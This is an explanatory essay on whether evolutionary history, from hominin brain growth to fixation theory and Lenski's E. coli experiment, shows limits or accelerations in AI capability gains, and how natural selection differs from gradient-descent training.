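# What Evolutionary History Can and Cannot Tell Us About Limits to AI Capability Gains

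## The arguments from evolution and the biology they rest on

Before people began to build artificial intelligence (AI), evolution by natural selection was the only known process that had produced general intelligence, so forecasters have looked to the history of life for evidence about how far and how fast AI capabilities can rise. They have drawn opposite conclusions. Some expect engineers to go further in less time, because evolution produced human minds without foresight and the last stretch from ape to human went quickly. Others point out that evolution needed billions of years, reached human-level intelligence once, and then stopped enlarging brains. Both readings concern capability gains, meaning increases in what AI systems can do, whether from more computation, better algorithms or more data.

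### Evolution and machine learning in outline

Every organism inherits a genome, the DNA that guides how its body develops. Mutations, which are mostly copying errors, alter that DNA without regard to what would help the organism. Some of the resulting variants leave their carriers with more offspring than others do. Biologists use "fitness" to mean the expected reproductive success of an organism or gene variant relative to others in its population. Natural selection is the process by which fitter variants make up a larger share of the population over generations. It can be very slow. In a large population, a variant that raises reproduction by 1 percent needs about 700 generations to spread from a thousandth of the population to half of it. For humans, at 20 years per generation, that takes about 14,000 years.

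An animal's brain also changes as it learns during its life, and almost none of that learning enters the genome. Learning is much faster than evolution. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes a conservative two updates a second in a human brain and a generation of 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates in one person for each round of selection. (The "sharp left turn" is a hypothesised sudden, general jump in AI capabilities.) Most of what a person learns is lost when they die, but humans can teach some of it to their children, who then have better material to learn from.

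Current AI systems are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets those numbers. In gradient descent, the standard method, a computer runs the network on some examples and measures its error. It then calculates, for every parameter at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves all of them slightly in the direction that lowers it. Then it does the same with the next examples. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, and the error reflects how badly the network predicted each next word. Researchers count the total training computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. (FLOPS, operations per second, is a speed.)

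A scaling law is a measured relationship between a model's error and the computation, data and parameters used to train it. A common form is L = E + a·C^(−b), where L is the error, C is the training computation, E is the error that no amount of computation removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the data. If b were 0.05, each tenfold increase in computation would remove about 11 percent of the error remaining above E. The curve is smooth, but it describes only prediction error and doesn't show how a given fall in error turns into new abilities.

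Training has no exact counterpart in biology. It resembles evolution in that it can start from random settings and proceeds by small steps, and it resembles lifetime learning in that a single network changes in response to its training data. Andrej Karpathy, who helped found the AI company OpenAI, gave another reason for caution in an October 2025 interview that Willison excerpted. He said that developers train models to imitate people and the data people have put on the internet, which is nothing like the process that made brains. A language model begins with the written results of human culture, which no early human had.

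### Four arguments from the same history

The argument for feasibility goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec. According to Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, anything that evolution has built cannot be impossibly hard to design. The comparison was with flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and once engineers had engines with enough power for their weight, they surpassed biological flight within a few decades. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, states roughly as follows:

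1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then humans can produce AI of at least that level before long.

"Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers supports the second premise by noting that evolution works without forethought, so designers who have some should in principle be much faster. He allows that one can resist this argument by holding that evolution needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complex for anyone to reproduce.

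Moravec's bolder predictions about timing were wrong. Moravec estimated that computers of the day were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system, that the gap could close in ten years, and that human equivalence might follow within the next decade. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), which carries the file initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that the ideas of the time might not be enough even with a billion times the processing power. The existence of brains shows that a solution exists, but not how many ideas are still missing.

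Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, separate two versions of the feasibility argument that people tend to conflate. One, the argument from problem difficulty, treats evolution's success as a sign that workable designs for intelligence are not too hard to find, and infers that engineers will find one by some method. This argument depends heavily on the step from "not too hard for evolution" to "not extremely hard for engineers". Confidence in that step has to come from evidence about engineers, and someone with enough of that evidence would hardly need the evolutionary argument.

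The argument from evolutionary algorithms is more literal. Programmers would run mutation and selection inside a computer, on a scale that matches the relevant part of natural history, and get comparable results. It is doubtful whether they would have enough computation. Shulman and Bostrom judged that a straightforward simulation would stay out of reach even after another century of improvement in computer chips. An engineer could cut a lot of waste, because much of natural selection involved things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that were reliably lethal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much computation this would save. Both versions of the argument also assume that evolution did not just get lucky on Earth. The existence of humans is weak support for that assumption, because planets where intelligence failed to evolve have nobody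 on them to observe the failure.

The debate over whether AI can do hard intellectual work is out of date. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof, found together with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, which independent mathematicians had confirmed with several proof-checkers by the next day. The open questions in December 2026 are how quickly further gains will come and whether they will level off.

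On pace, the best-known argument from evolution is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. It concerns hominins, the species on the human branch since it split from the chimpanzee branch. The case in Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, comes down to this:

1. Hominins made large cognitive gains without needing exponentially more evolution for each one.
2. Humans have never been able to reinvest their discoveries in bigger brains, faster neurons or better neural algorithms, whereas an AI can reinvest in its own hardware and software.
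3. A system that can reinvest in this way should improve much faster than human civilisation has.

The evidence for the first premise is that the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky calls this incredibly oversimplified and grants that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger over time, so a later period would contain more selection than an earlier one of the same length. Still, the observation counts against any view that each gain in intelligence must be many times harder than the last. Most of the predicted speed comes from the second premise, which does not rest on biology.

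Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, has drawn a looser parallel. According to the LessWrong post *an observation on self play*, he gave a talk in which he showed a graph of brain mass against body mass, where the line for hominids is steeper than the line for other animals. He suggested that AI researchers, similarly, may so far have found only the first of several scaling laws. The graph offers a precedent for a change of slope, but it doesn't identify a mechanism that would cause one in a neural network.

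The argument for a ceiling starts from the end of the same story:

1. Hominin brains grew for a long time and then stopped growing.
2. Selection would have gone on enlarging them if extra intelligence had kept repaying its cost.
3. Returns to intelligence therefore fall off near the human level, and AI will meet the same decline.

In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian says that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. Miles (2024), in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets*, makes the stronger claim that evolution can never produce anything smarter than humans. Even Yudkowsky thinks it plausible that returns have levelled off in recent human history, but these might be reproductive returns. Cleverer people don't necessarily have more children, and selection favours intelligence only when they do.

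Chalmers illustrates the worry about diminishing returns with a simple numerical example. If a 10 percent increase in intelligence lets a system design a successor only 5 percent better, which designs one 2.5 percent better, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. But nothing in the history of brains fixes those percentages for machines, and Chalmers sees little reason to expect a limit exactly at the human level.

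*Superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel in The Intrinsic Perspective, argues for a ceiling on different grounds, namely trade-offs. No organism is the fittest in every environment, and Hoel expects the same of minds, so that improvement at some problems worsens performance at others. He models this on the "no free lunch" theorems, mathematical results showing that any algorithm's advantage on one class of problems is offset on another. Hoel acknowledges that the theorems cover all possible problems without weighting them by how likely they are to arise, so he relies on a broader principle instead. One reader replied that humans still beat lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs must limit performance at some point, but that point could be far above the human level. Hoel has since conceded that single AI agents now do well across multiple tasks,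 but he still holds that true superintelligence is impossible.

The last argument is about barriers. Miles takes its biology from the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who listed eight major transitions in the history of life. Each transition changed the units that evolve or how information passes between generations. The eighth was language, and the high intelligence that came with it.

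1. Out of more than a billion animal species, one made the transition to human-level intelligence.
2. A step that rare is a discontinuity, which gradual improvement does not reliably cross.
3. AI development may therefore stall at similar steps, including some that no species has yet reached.

Miles does not go as far as the third line and uses the billion-to-one figure to argue about the temperament of future AI. As a claim about capabilities, the figure has two weaknesses. First, a count of species is a poor measure of the odds because the first species to arrive can shut out the rest. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have occupied the niche of dominant tool-user and driven their closest relatives extinct. Second, a model that trains on human text starts after the language transition, so any barriers ahead of it are different ones.

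### Three kinds of limit

All four arguments use what evolution did, or failed to do, as evidence of what AI developers can do. Whether the inference is sound depends on which of three possible sources a given limit came from.

The way natural selection searches limits the designs it can find. The vertebrate eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve passes through the retina. Moravec points out that the octopus eye, which evolved separately, has no blind spot because its nerve attaches at the back. The better layout was therefore physically possible, but selection works through small changes to what already exists, each of which must be advantageous, so it could not redesign the vertebrate eye from scratch.

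Bodily limits on the brain come from its biological materials, its energy needs and childbirth. The human brain uses roughly 20 percent of the body's energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. Either constraint could limit brain size even if a larger brain would think better.

A limit of the problem comes from the difficulty of intelligent behaviour itself. Moravec observes that finding the best assembly of parts usually means examining a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. Ten options for each of twelve parts give a trillion combinations, for a programmer as much as for natural selection. A designer who can split the task into two independent halves of six parts each has only two million to try, though the result is usually less efficient. Understanding the structure of the task can therefore loosen even this kind of limit, but no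 change of method or material removes it.

Bostrom and Anders Sandberg (2009) sorted limits in a similar way when they asked which features of the human body people could hope to improve. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, they propose asking why humans have not already evolved any supposed improvement. A summary of their approach, *evolution heuristic*, gives three answers that would justify optimism. The environment may have changed, so that an old trade-off no longer holds. Evolution may have been selecting for reproduction when people want something else. Or the change may be one that technology can make but natural selection could not.

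Only limits set by the problem itself transfer to AI automatically, because they would apply to any designer using any material. AI is not constrained by the width of a birth canal or by 20-year generations. It has its own limits in the supply of chips, electricity and training data, and gradient descent can fail in its own ways, but the evidence for those limits has to come from AI. A fact about evolution is therefore evidence about AI's ceiling only to the extent that the difficulty of the problem explains it. Miles's ceiling does not qualify, because the explanation offered is that culture freed humans from natural selection, leaving it nothing to act on, and that is a limit of the search. Hoel's trade-offs would qualify if they held at the relevant level. The halt in brain growth could have any of the three sources, or a mixture, and the fact that growth stopped does not show which.

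Hopeful arguments need the same scrutiny, since evolution had some advantages that engineers lack. It acted on an enormous number of organisms at once. It also tested them in the physical world for free, whereas developers who want physically realistic tests have to simulate the world or build robots.

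## Natural selection as a search process, and how training a network differs

### How a useful mutation spreads

Most useful mutations vanish soon after they arise. Each starts in a single individual, which may die young or happen to leave no offspring, so the mutation's survival through the first few generations depends mainly on luck. Geneticists write a mutation's advantage as s, meaning that carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that non-carriers leave. In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane calculated that a new mutation's chance of fixation, or spreading to every member of the population, is about 2s, whatever the population's size. Even a 3 percent advantage, which is large for a mutation, gives only a 6 percent chance of fixation.

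The formula has held up well. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated a single mutation in a population of 250,000 until it had taken over or died out. The simulation was repeated 200,000 times for each value of s. The results matched 2s when s was small and fell below it when s was large, because a probability cannot exceed 1. Boenkost, González Casanova and colleagues (2021), in *Haldane’s formula in Cannings models*, proved a more general version that divides 2s by the variance in the number of offspring. Where a few lucky individuals produce most of the young, chance eliminates even more of the good mutations.

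A mutation that spreads takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach all N members of a population, where s is its fitness advantage. While the mutation is rare, the number of carriers grows by a factor of 1 + s each generation, so it takes roughly ln(N)/s generations to become common. The last non-carriers take about as long to disappear. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, works through a case with s = 3 percent and N = 500,000. That gives 2 ln(500,000)/0.03, or about 875 generations, which is 17,500 years for a species with 20-year generations.

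The wait for a mutation that will spread through a population can be longer than the time it then takes to spread. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA letters, a particular mutation appears about once every 100 generations. If each appearance has a 6 percent chance of spreading, the average wait is about 1,700 generations.

Mutations that depend on each other generally have to spread one after another. Suppose that mutation A is useful by itself, and that B gives a 5 percent advantage, but only to individuals that also have A. While 1 percent of the population has A, B helps only one in a hundred of its carriers. Its average advantage is then 0.05 percent and its chance of fixation is 0.1 percent. Once everyone has A, that chance rises to 10 percent, so B is unlikely to spread until A has finished spreading. A mechanism with ten such parts needs ten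 rounds of spreading. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* shows mathematically that when useful mutations are rare enough, one will normally reach fixation before the next appears.

In *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020) applied fixation theory to the idea, defended by Noam Chomsky and others, that one mutation gave humans the capacity for syntax. Part of the argument for that idea was that several mutations could not have spread in the time available, about 100,000 years in a population of at most 15,000 or so. In a population of that size, a mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes about 640 generations to spread, so only five or six could spread one after another in that time. But many small mutations can spread at once if each is useful without the others. One huge mutation is more likely to spread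 if it occurs, but it is so much less likely to occur that a medium number of medium-sized mutations is the more probable explanation.

None of these waiting times applies to AI. A developer who finds an improvement can install it in every copy of a model the same day, and an engineer can design ten interdependent parts together. Gradient descent does have a milder form of this delay. If a network's output depends on the product of two parameters, a and b, the derivative with respect to b is proportional to a, so training barely changes b while a is close to zero. But the two change together, and as each grows, the other changes faster.

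### What keeps selection from finding better designs

Chance limits how precisely selection can tune a trait, as well as how fast. Random genetic drift, the change in a variant's frequency due to chance differences in who reproduces, overwhelms any advantage much smaller than 1/Ne. Ne is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population with the same amount of drift. It ranges from about 100,000 in multicellular organisms to about a billion in bacteria (Lynch 2018, *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*). An improvement worth one part in a million can therefore spread by selection in bacteria, while in most animals its fate depends almost entirely on chance. Lynch calls this limit the drift barrier. In Lynch's model, mutations tend to push a trait away from its optimum and selection pulls it back, so the average settles short of the best value by an amount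 that depends on population size.

The main evidence for the drift barrier comes from mutation rates. Most mutations that affect fitness are harmful, so selection should keep lowering the mutation rate until the benefit of a further reduction is too small for selection to overcome drift. In *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type*, de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues (2026) report that rates per generation are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled relatives of animals and plants, which have huge populations, than in vertebrates. They find it less clear that drift explains the differences among vertebrates. In *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum*, laboratory populations that lacked an important DNA repair system quickly evolved lower mutation rates by other means, which suggests that considerable improvements in accuracy were possible but had not evolved in nature. The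 drift barrier does not explain everything biologists have attributed to it. *Mammals with Small Populations Do Not Exhibit Larger Genomes* tested the claim that drift allows genomes to grow in small populations, and found that the correlation disappeared after accounting for shared ancestry.

The drift barrier matters to the argument from stalled brains because hominins had small populations. Their effective population size was 10,000 to 15,000, so selection was too weak to promote a neural refinement that raised fitness by less than about one part in 10,000, even if thousands of such refinements would have added up to a much better brain. Training is also noisy, since each gradient comes from a sample of the data, but developers can reduce the noise by averaging over more examples, while a species cannot choose to have a larger population.

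Genes with many effects also constrain evolution. A mutation that improves one trait often damages others, and the more traits it affects, the less likely it is to help overall. Ronald Fisher put this into a geometric model in 1930, with each trait as one dimension of a space and the ideal organism as a point in it. A random mutation whose size is a fifth of the distance to that point brings the organism closer about 31 percent of the time with 25 traits, and about 2 percent of the time with 400. Random changes to a neural network have the same problem. Gradient descent avoids most of it, because the derivative for each parameter already adds up that parameter's good and bad effects across the examples. The conflicts between those effects remain, though. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation*, point out that when examples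 pull a parameter in opposite directions, training settles on a compromise that fits the average.

Development narrows the options further, because selection can only choose among bodies that embryos can build. Almost all mammals, including giraffes, have seven neck vertebrae. A giraffe might well do better with more, but mutations that change the number also tend to disrupt other parts of the embryo. Engineers also inherit designs and often keep them for convenience, but they can discard them and start again.

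Natural selection can also get stuck at local optima, which are designs that every available single mutation would make worse. A population at a local optimum tends to stay there even if a far better design is five mutations away. The vertebrate eye's blind spot is probably an example. Selection also doesn't favor a part for its future usefulness, so a half-built part has to provide a net benefit now, perhaps by doing some other job, as feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before they helped any of them fly. Gradient descent doesn't account for future usefulness either, since it follows the local slope of the error. It gets stuck less often because large networks have far more parameters than they need, and with so many dimensions, some direction usually still lowers the error. An engineer can deliberately accept a worse product this year to get a better one later.

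All five constraints are mainly limits of the search. Only the conflicts between traits can also be limits of the problem itself, and only when no design could serve both traits at once.

### How the search itself can improve

Evolvability, the capacity of a population to produce heritable variation that selection can use, differs between organisms and can increase. Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, noted that programmers had mostly failed to improve ordinary software by random mutation and selection, because almost any random change breaks a program. Living things tolerate mutation much better. Wagner and Altenberg concluded that whether mutation and selection produce improvements depends on how changes in the genes map onto changes in the body. A modular map helps because each part can improve without harming the rest. For example,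 the genes affecting the jaw have little effect on the legs. They suggested that such a map can evolve when selection pushes one set of traits in a new direction while holding others steady, since that favours mutations that cut the links between the two sets.

In *Evolvability*, Kirschner and Gerhart (1998) looked for the properties of cells and embryos that make useful variation more likely. One is exploratory growth. When a mutation lengthens a limb bone, the organism does not need matching mutations for muscles, nerves and blood vessels. Nerves grow out in excess and survive where they reach a target, and vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen. Another is weak linkage, where a signal only switches on a response the cell already has ready, so evolution can easily connect an old response to a new signal. Both properties reduce the number of mutations that must wait for earlier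 ones, because one genetic change can produce a coordinated change in the whole limb.

Biologists disagree about how these properties arose. Selection cannot favour a trait because it will benefit distant descendants, so evolvability may largely be a by-product. For example, an embryo that can cope with injury or cold will also cope with many mutations. Whatever the cause, when a search improves as it goes, the time it takes is a less reliable measure of difficulty. If hominins inherited a more evolvable brain than early fish had, their rapid gains partly reflect a better search, and only partly how hard the next level of intelligence was to reach.

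Neural networks start with an advantage here because a small change in a parameter usually makes a small change in behaviour, whereas a small change in ordinary code often stops the program from running. Erden and Faltings think that AI could borrow more from biological development, and built two learning systems around principles such as weak linkage. A designer can adopt such a principle for its future benefits, which natural selection cannot do.

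### How much information selection can store

Another way to measure the search, taken from information theory, is by how many bits selection can add to a genome in each generation. One bit settles one yes-or-no question, so specifying one of DNA's four letters takes two bits.

A popular argument holds that natural selection can add only a few bits of information to a genome per generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive, selection has kept one in eight, which provides log₂(8) = 3 bits. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) used this limit to argue that the meaningful part of the human genome must be small. Yudkowsky later added that a simple simulation had failed to reproduce the predicted bound. A second version of the program, by Wei Dai, implied that the whole genome could be meaningful under some conditions.

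In an earlier model by the physicist David MacKay, a population without sex gains at most about 1 bit per generation, because good mutations in different individuals compete with each other. Sex brings these mutations together in the same offspring, which raises the gain to the order of √G bits, where G is the size of the genome. For a genome of 100 million sites, that would be around 10,000 bits per generation. The model assumes that each gene adds a fixed amount to fitness regardless of the others, which is unrealistic for genes that interact, so the figure is not a safe estimate for any actual species.

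Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound on how much information a population can gain through selection each generation. They measured information by comparing where a population ends up under selection with where it would end up through mutation and drift alone. The gain per generation cannot exceed k·N·C, where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies between individuals, and k is 1 for asexual populations and 2 for sexual populations when selection acts on both parents. Earlier results had put the limit at about C. The new limit is higher because weak selection on many genes at once can shift a trait a long way while hardly changing the frequency of any single variant. Strong selection on one gene gains only about one bit per unit of C.

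With an effective population of 10,000 and a modest C of 0.03, the new bound allows 600 bits per generation. Over a million generations, that is 600 million bits, a tenth of the human genome's maximum capacity. Hledík and colleagues doubt that this happened, because some selection was surely strong and changing conditions would have undone part of the progress. But the old claim that selection can accumulate information only very slowly no longer holds, so nobody can use it to show that the step from ape to human must have been simple.

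Training on text supplies information much faster than natural selection does. A network that gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight receives 3 bits when it sees that word, and the training text contains trillions of words. Some other kinds of training are closer to selection. For example, when developers reward a model only for whether its final answer is right, each attempt yields at most one bit, however many steps it took. A better algorithm cannot raise that limit, so engineers have to find richer feedback or run more attempts.

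The genome is also far too small to list every connection in a human brain. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, estimates the gap in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019). A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least a thousand connections. Naming the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a full wiring list would need around 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, some 600,000 times too few. It must therefore encode rules for growing a brain, and experience must supply much of the detail. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck and argues that it forced evolution to find compact, general wiring rules that let many animals function almost from birth.

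The genomic bottleneck gives some support to optimists about AI. Whatever is innate in human intelligence fits into less than a gigabyte, along with the instructions for the rest of the body, so the design AI still lacks is probably not astronomically long, though even a short design can be very hard to find. Neural networks don't have this size limit. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters holds over 2,000 times as much data as the genome, and developers can copy every parameter into its successor.

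### Evolution as a restricted form of learning

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours a Darwinian process could reach in a feasible amount of time. He treats an organism as a function from situations to responses, and assumes there is an ideal function that gives the best response in every situation. An organism's performance is the average agreement between its responses and the ideal ones. In each generation the organism has a limited number of mutants, each mutant meets a limited number of situations, and selection keeps one of those that performed well enough. Valiant uses "evolvable" more narrowly than biologists do. He calls a class of functions evolvable if this process reliably gets close to any ideal function in the class, and the numbers of generations, mutants and situations it needs grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's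 size.

Every class that is evolvable in this sense is also learnable, but some learnable classes are not evolvable. A learner can examine individual examples, while selection acts only on a total score. Vitaly Feldman's *Evolvability from Learning Algorithms* (2008) shows that Valiant's process can reach exactly the same classes as a learner that may propose any function but receives only an approximate measure of how well that function correlates with the right answer.

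Parity is the standard example of what such a learner misses. In one version, there are 30 switches and a lamp that is on whenever an odd number of switches in a hidden group are on. There are about a billion possible groups. A guess that gets 14 of the 15 relevant switches right agrees with the lamp exactly half the time, and so does a guess that gets none right, so the score doesn't show how close a wrong guess is. The problem is easy for someone who can look at individual cases, because each observation gives one equation about the hidden group, and slightly more than 30 observations are usually enough to solve for it with school algebra.

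Gradient descent, as ordinarily used, does poorly on parity problems. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) showed that the gradient in these problems contains almost no information about which group of inputs determines the answer. This limit applies to natural selection and standard training, but not to an engineer, or to a trained model that has learned algebra and can write down the equations. We can infer little about intelligence from it, though, because most tasks in nature give some partial credit.

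Artem Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, went further and questioned whether populations reach even local optima. Biologists picture a landscape in which neighboring points are genomes that differ by one mutation and height is fitness. They had generally assumed that a population climbs to a nearby peak fairly quickly. Kaznatcheev constructed landscapes with a single peak and an uphill path to it from every other point. On these landscapes, the number of steps needed by a population that fixes one mutation at a time grows exponentially with the number of genes. On more rugged landscapes, if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no evolutionary process of any kind can find a local peak in feasible time.

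The second result applies to any method, including human engineering, so it is a limit of the problem itself. But it concerns the worst cases, and Kaznatcheev leaves open how common such landscapes are in nature. It also doesn't support a ceiling on capabilities, because a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving indefinitely, by smaller and smaller amounts. In AI, the practical goal is a low error rather than an exact minimum, and a network can be very capable while still far from that minimum.

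### Selection and gradient descent, step by step

Natural selection and gradient descent are alike in that both move along a slope. In a standard equation that Lynch uses for a trait with a bell-shaped distribution, selection changes the average each generation by the trait's genetic variance multiplied by the slope of the logarithm of average fitness. Gradient descent changes a parameter by the learning rate, which the developer sets, multiplied by the slope of the error. Unlike gradient descent, selection cannot calculate the slope. It acts only through the births and deaths of individuals that differ, and a trait with no genetic variance does not respond, however steep its slope.

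Natural selection and network training differ from the first step in the feedback they use. An organism's life produces one result, its number of surviving offspring, which reflects thousands of genes and a great deal of luck. That number does not show which genes contributed to it. Training uses backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards through the network, to calculate a derivative for every parameter. In total, this takes roughly as much computation as running the network three times.

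Random mutation also achieves far less per trial than a calculated step. Suppose that a network has a million parameters, and that a small gradient step lowers its error by 1 unit. A random step of the same length typically changes the error by only 1/√1,000,000, or a thousandth of a unit, because most of its movement is in directions that barely affect the error. Half the time, it makes the error worse. A process that imitates selection by testing 1,000 random mutants and keeping the best will typically lower the error by 0.0032 units. This takes 1,000 runs of the network, while the gradient step takes about as much computation as three runs, so the gradient is about 100,000 times as effective per run.

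Keeping only the best mutation discards the information in the other 999 scores. If the programmer averages all 1,000 mutations, weighting each by its score as evolution strategies do, the gain rises to about 0.03 units and the gap shrinks to around 10,000. Sexual populations get a similar benefit from mixing the genes of many survivors. The gap also depends on how many parameters matter. If only a hundred directions affect the error and the mutations stay within them, a random step is far more likely to point close to the best direction. Natural selection also acted on billions of organisms at once, so a per-trial comparison doesn't show how much each process accomplished in total.

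The two processes also differ in how much learning they preserve. Each gradient step starts from the parameters that the last one left, whereas most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. But training a network on a new task can destroy what it learned on an old one. Erden and Faltings treat this as a fundamental flaw of current methods. They also note that the loss doesn't occur if the old examples stay in the training data, so the network has the capacity for both tasks. A developer who has kept the data can usually avoid the problem by paying to keep training on it.

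Finally, developers can choose what to optimise, whereas natural selection always favours reproductive success. A developer can train a network directly on mathematics or programming, begin with easy problems and change the objective when progress slows. But training, unlike evolution, requires someone to define a score that a computer can calculate, and a good score is hard to define for much valuable work, such as judging whether a research direction is promising.

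### Trial and selection in AI research

These comparisons are between evolution and a single training run, which is only one part of how AI improves. Researchers also have to choose the network's structure, the data and the training method, and backpropagation provides no gradient for inventing a better architecture. They try many ideas, most of which fail, and the field copies those that work. Some of this search is now evolutionary, as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, where language models propose changes to programs and a selection process keeps the best. Evolution's slowness might therefore be a better guide to AI progress than the efficiency of gradient descent suggests.

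Yudkowsky gives the main reasons to doubt it. People can plan several parts in advance, learn from one failed test, and concentrate on the component that caused the failure. They can also copy one another's inventions. A programmer can post code for everyone to use, whereas foxes gain nothing when snakes evolve a better venom. One reader of the same essay replied that blind trial and error may still be worthwhile when each test takes few resources. Another replied that it may find improvements that rational analysis would miss, especially in systems too complex to understand. Large neural networks are such systems, and researchers often discover that a change helps long before they can explain why.

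Selection among research ideas also has something like a drift barrier. If a model scores about 80 percent on a test of 1,000 questions, the score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a change that adds half a point is indistinguishable from luck. Researchers can halve this error by using four times as many questions, but to average out noise from the training itself, they have to repeat the whole run. The largest runs are so expensive that developers seldom repeat them, and they choose most of their methods from trials on smaller models, hoping that what works there will also work in the full-sized one.

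## Evolution experiments with bacteria and software

Nobody can rerun the evolution of the human brain, but bacteria and computer programs reproduce fast enough for researchers to watch natural selection over thousands of generations and restart it from an earlier point.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

The best-known of these experiments began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a single strain. Each day a researcher moves 1 percent of each population into a fresh flask with a little glucose, where it grows a hundredfold before the food runs out. That growth takes about 6.6 doublings, or generations, so a year of uninterrupted transfers covers about 2,400 generations. The researchers keep all other conditions as constant as they can. Every 500 generations they freeze a sample of each population, which they can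 later revive and grow alongside its descendants. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the experiment had reached 82,500 generations by November 2025. The same number of human generations would take about 1.65 million years.

To measure fitness, the researchers grow the evolved bacteria and the ancestor together, then divide the evolved bacteria's growth rate by the ancestor's. A fitness of 1.5 means that the evolved bacteria double three times while the ancestor doubles twice.

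Biologists had often presumed that a population in a constant environment would eventually run out of improvements. In 2013 Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski tested this by fitting two curves to 50,000 generations of data. In both, w is fitness and t is the number of generations:

- w = 1 + 0.7007·t/(t + 4431), which levels off just above 1.7
- w = (0.00515·t + 1)^0.0950, a power law, which has no ceiling

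Both curves slow down, but the power law fitted better. It gives fitness after t generations as (0.00515t + 1)^0.0950, which is 1.37 after 5,000 generations, 1.70 after 50,000 and 2.11 after 500,000. Each tenfold increase in time multiplies fitness by about 1.24.

At 50,000 generations the two curves are only 3 percent apart, so telling them apart required very precise measurements. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues ran more than 1,100 further competitions with nine of the populations, reported in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories in the long-term evolution experiment* (2015). Between generations 40,000 and 60,000, the curve with a ceiling predicted a fitness gain of 1.3 percent and the power law predicted 3.9 percent. The actual gain was 5.1 percent.

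Selection was still acting on the bacteria much later. In one population, Alexa Morton, who managed Barrick's laboratory in Texas, found a single red colony among a hundred or so white ones at generation 80,000. About half the colonies were red by generation 80,500, and all 54 colonies were red by 80,767. The colour gives no advantage in the flask, so the red cells probably spread because they also carried a useful mutation.

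None of this proves that fitness can rise forever. The power law climbs so slowly that, even millions of generations ahead, it predicts growth rates that some bacteria already achieve. A limit could exist far above any fitness the experiment will reach. Fitness here also means success in competition under the conditions in this experiment's flasks. *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer but larger cells than the ancestor when each grows alone.

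The result does not fit well with Yudkowsky's claim that hominins did not need exponentially more evolution for each cognitive gain. The bacteria needed ten times as many generations for each 24 percent gain in fitness. The environment may explain the difference. The bacteria had one fixed task, while hominins moved into new habitats and ways of life, so selection could improve new traits.

### Why the gains shrink

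The usual explanation is diminishing-returns epistasis. Epistasis means that a mutation's effect depends on the carrier's other mutations. With diminishing returns, a useful mutation helps less in a carrier that is already fitter. Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025) mentions that the ancestral bacteria took about an hour to start growing after each transfer, and that their descendants start much sooner. A mutation that halves this delay, for example, would save 30 minutes in the ancestor but only 5 minutes in a strain that has already cut the delay to 10.

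Wiser, Ribeck and Lenski derived their power law from a model that combines diminishing returns with competition between beneficial mutations in an asexual population. The model predicted that fitness would rise faster at a higher mutation rate. Three of the nine populations that Lenski and colleagues tested had evolved mutation rates about 100 times higher than the ancestor's, and those three were the fittest. But the nine populations typically differed in fitness by only about 5 percent, so a hundredfold increase in the mutation rate had added very little.

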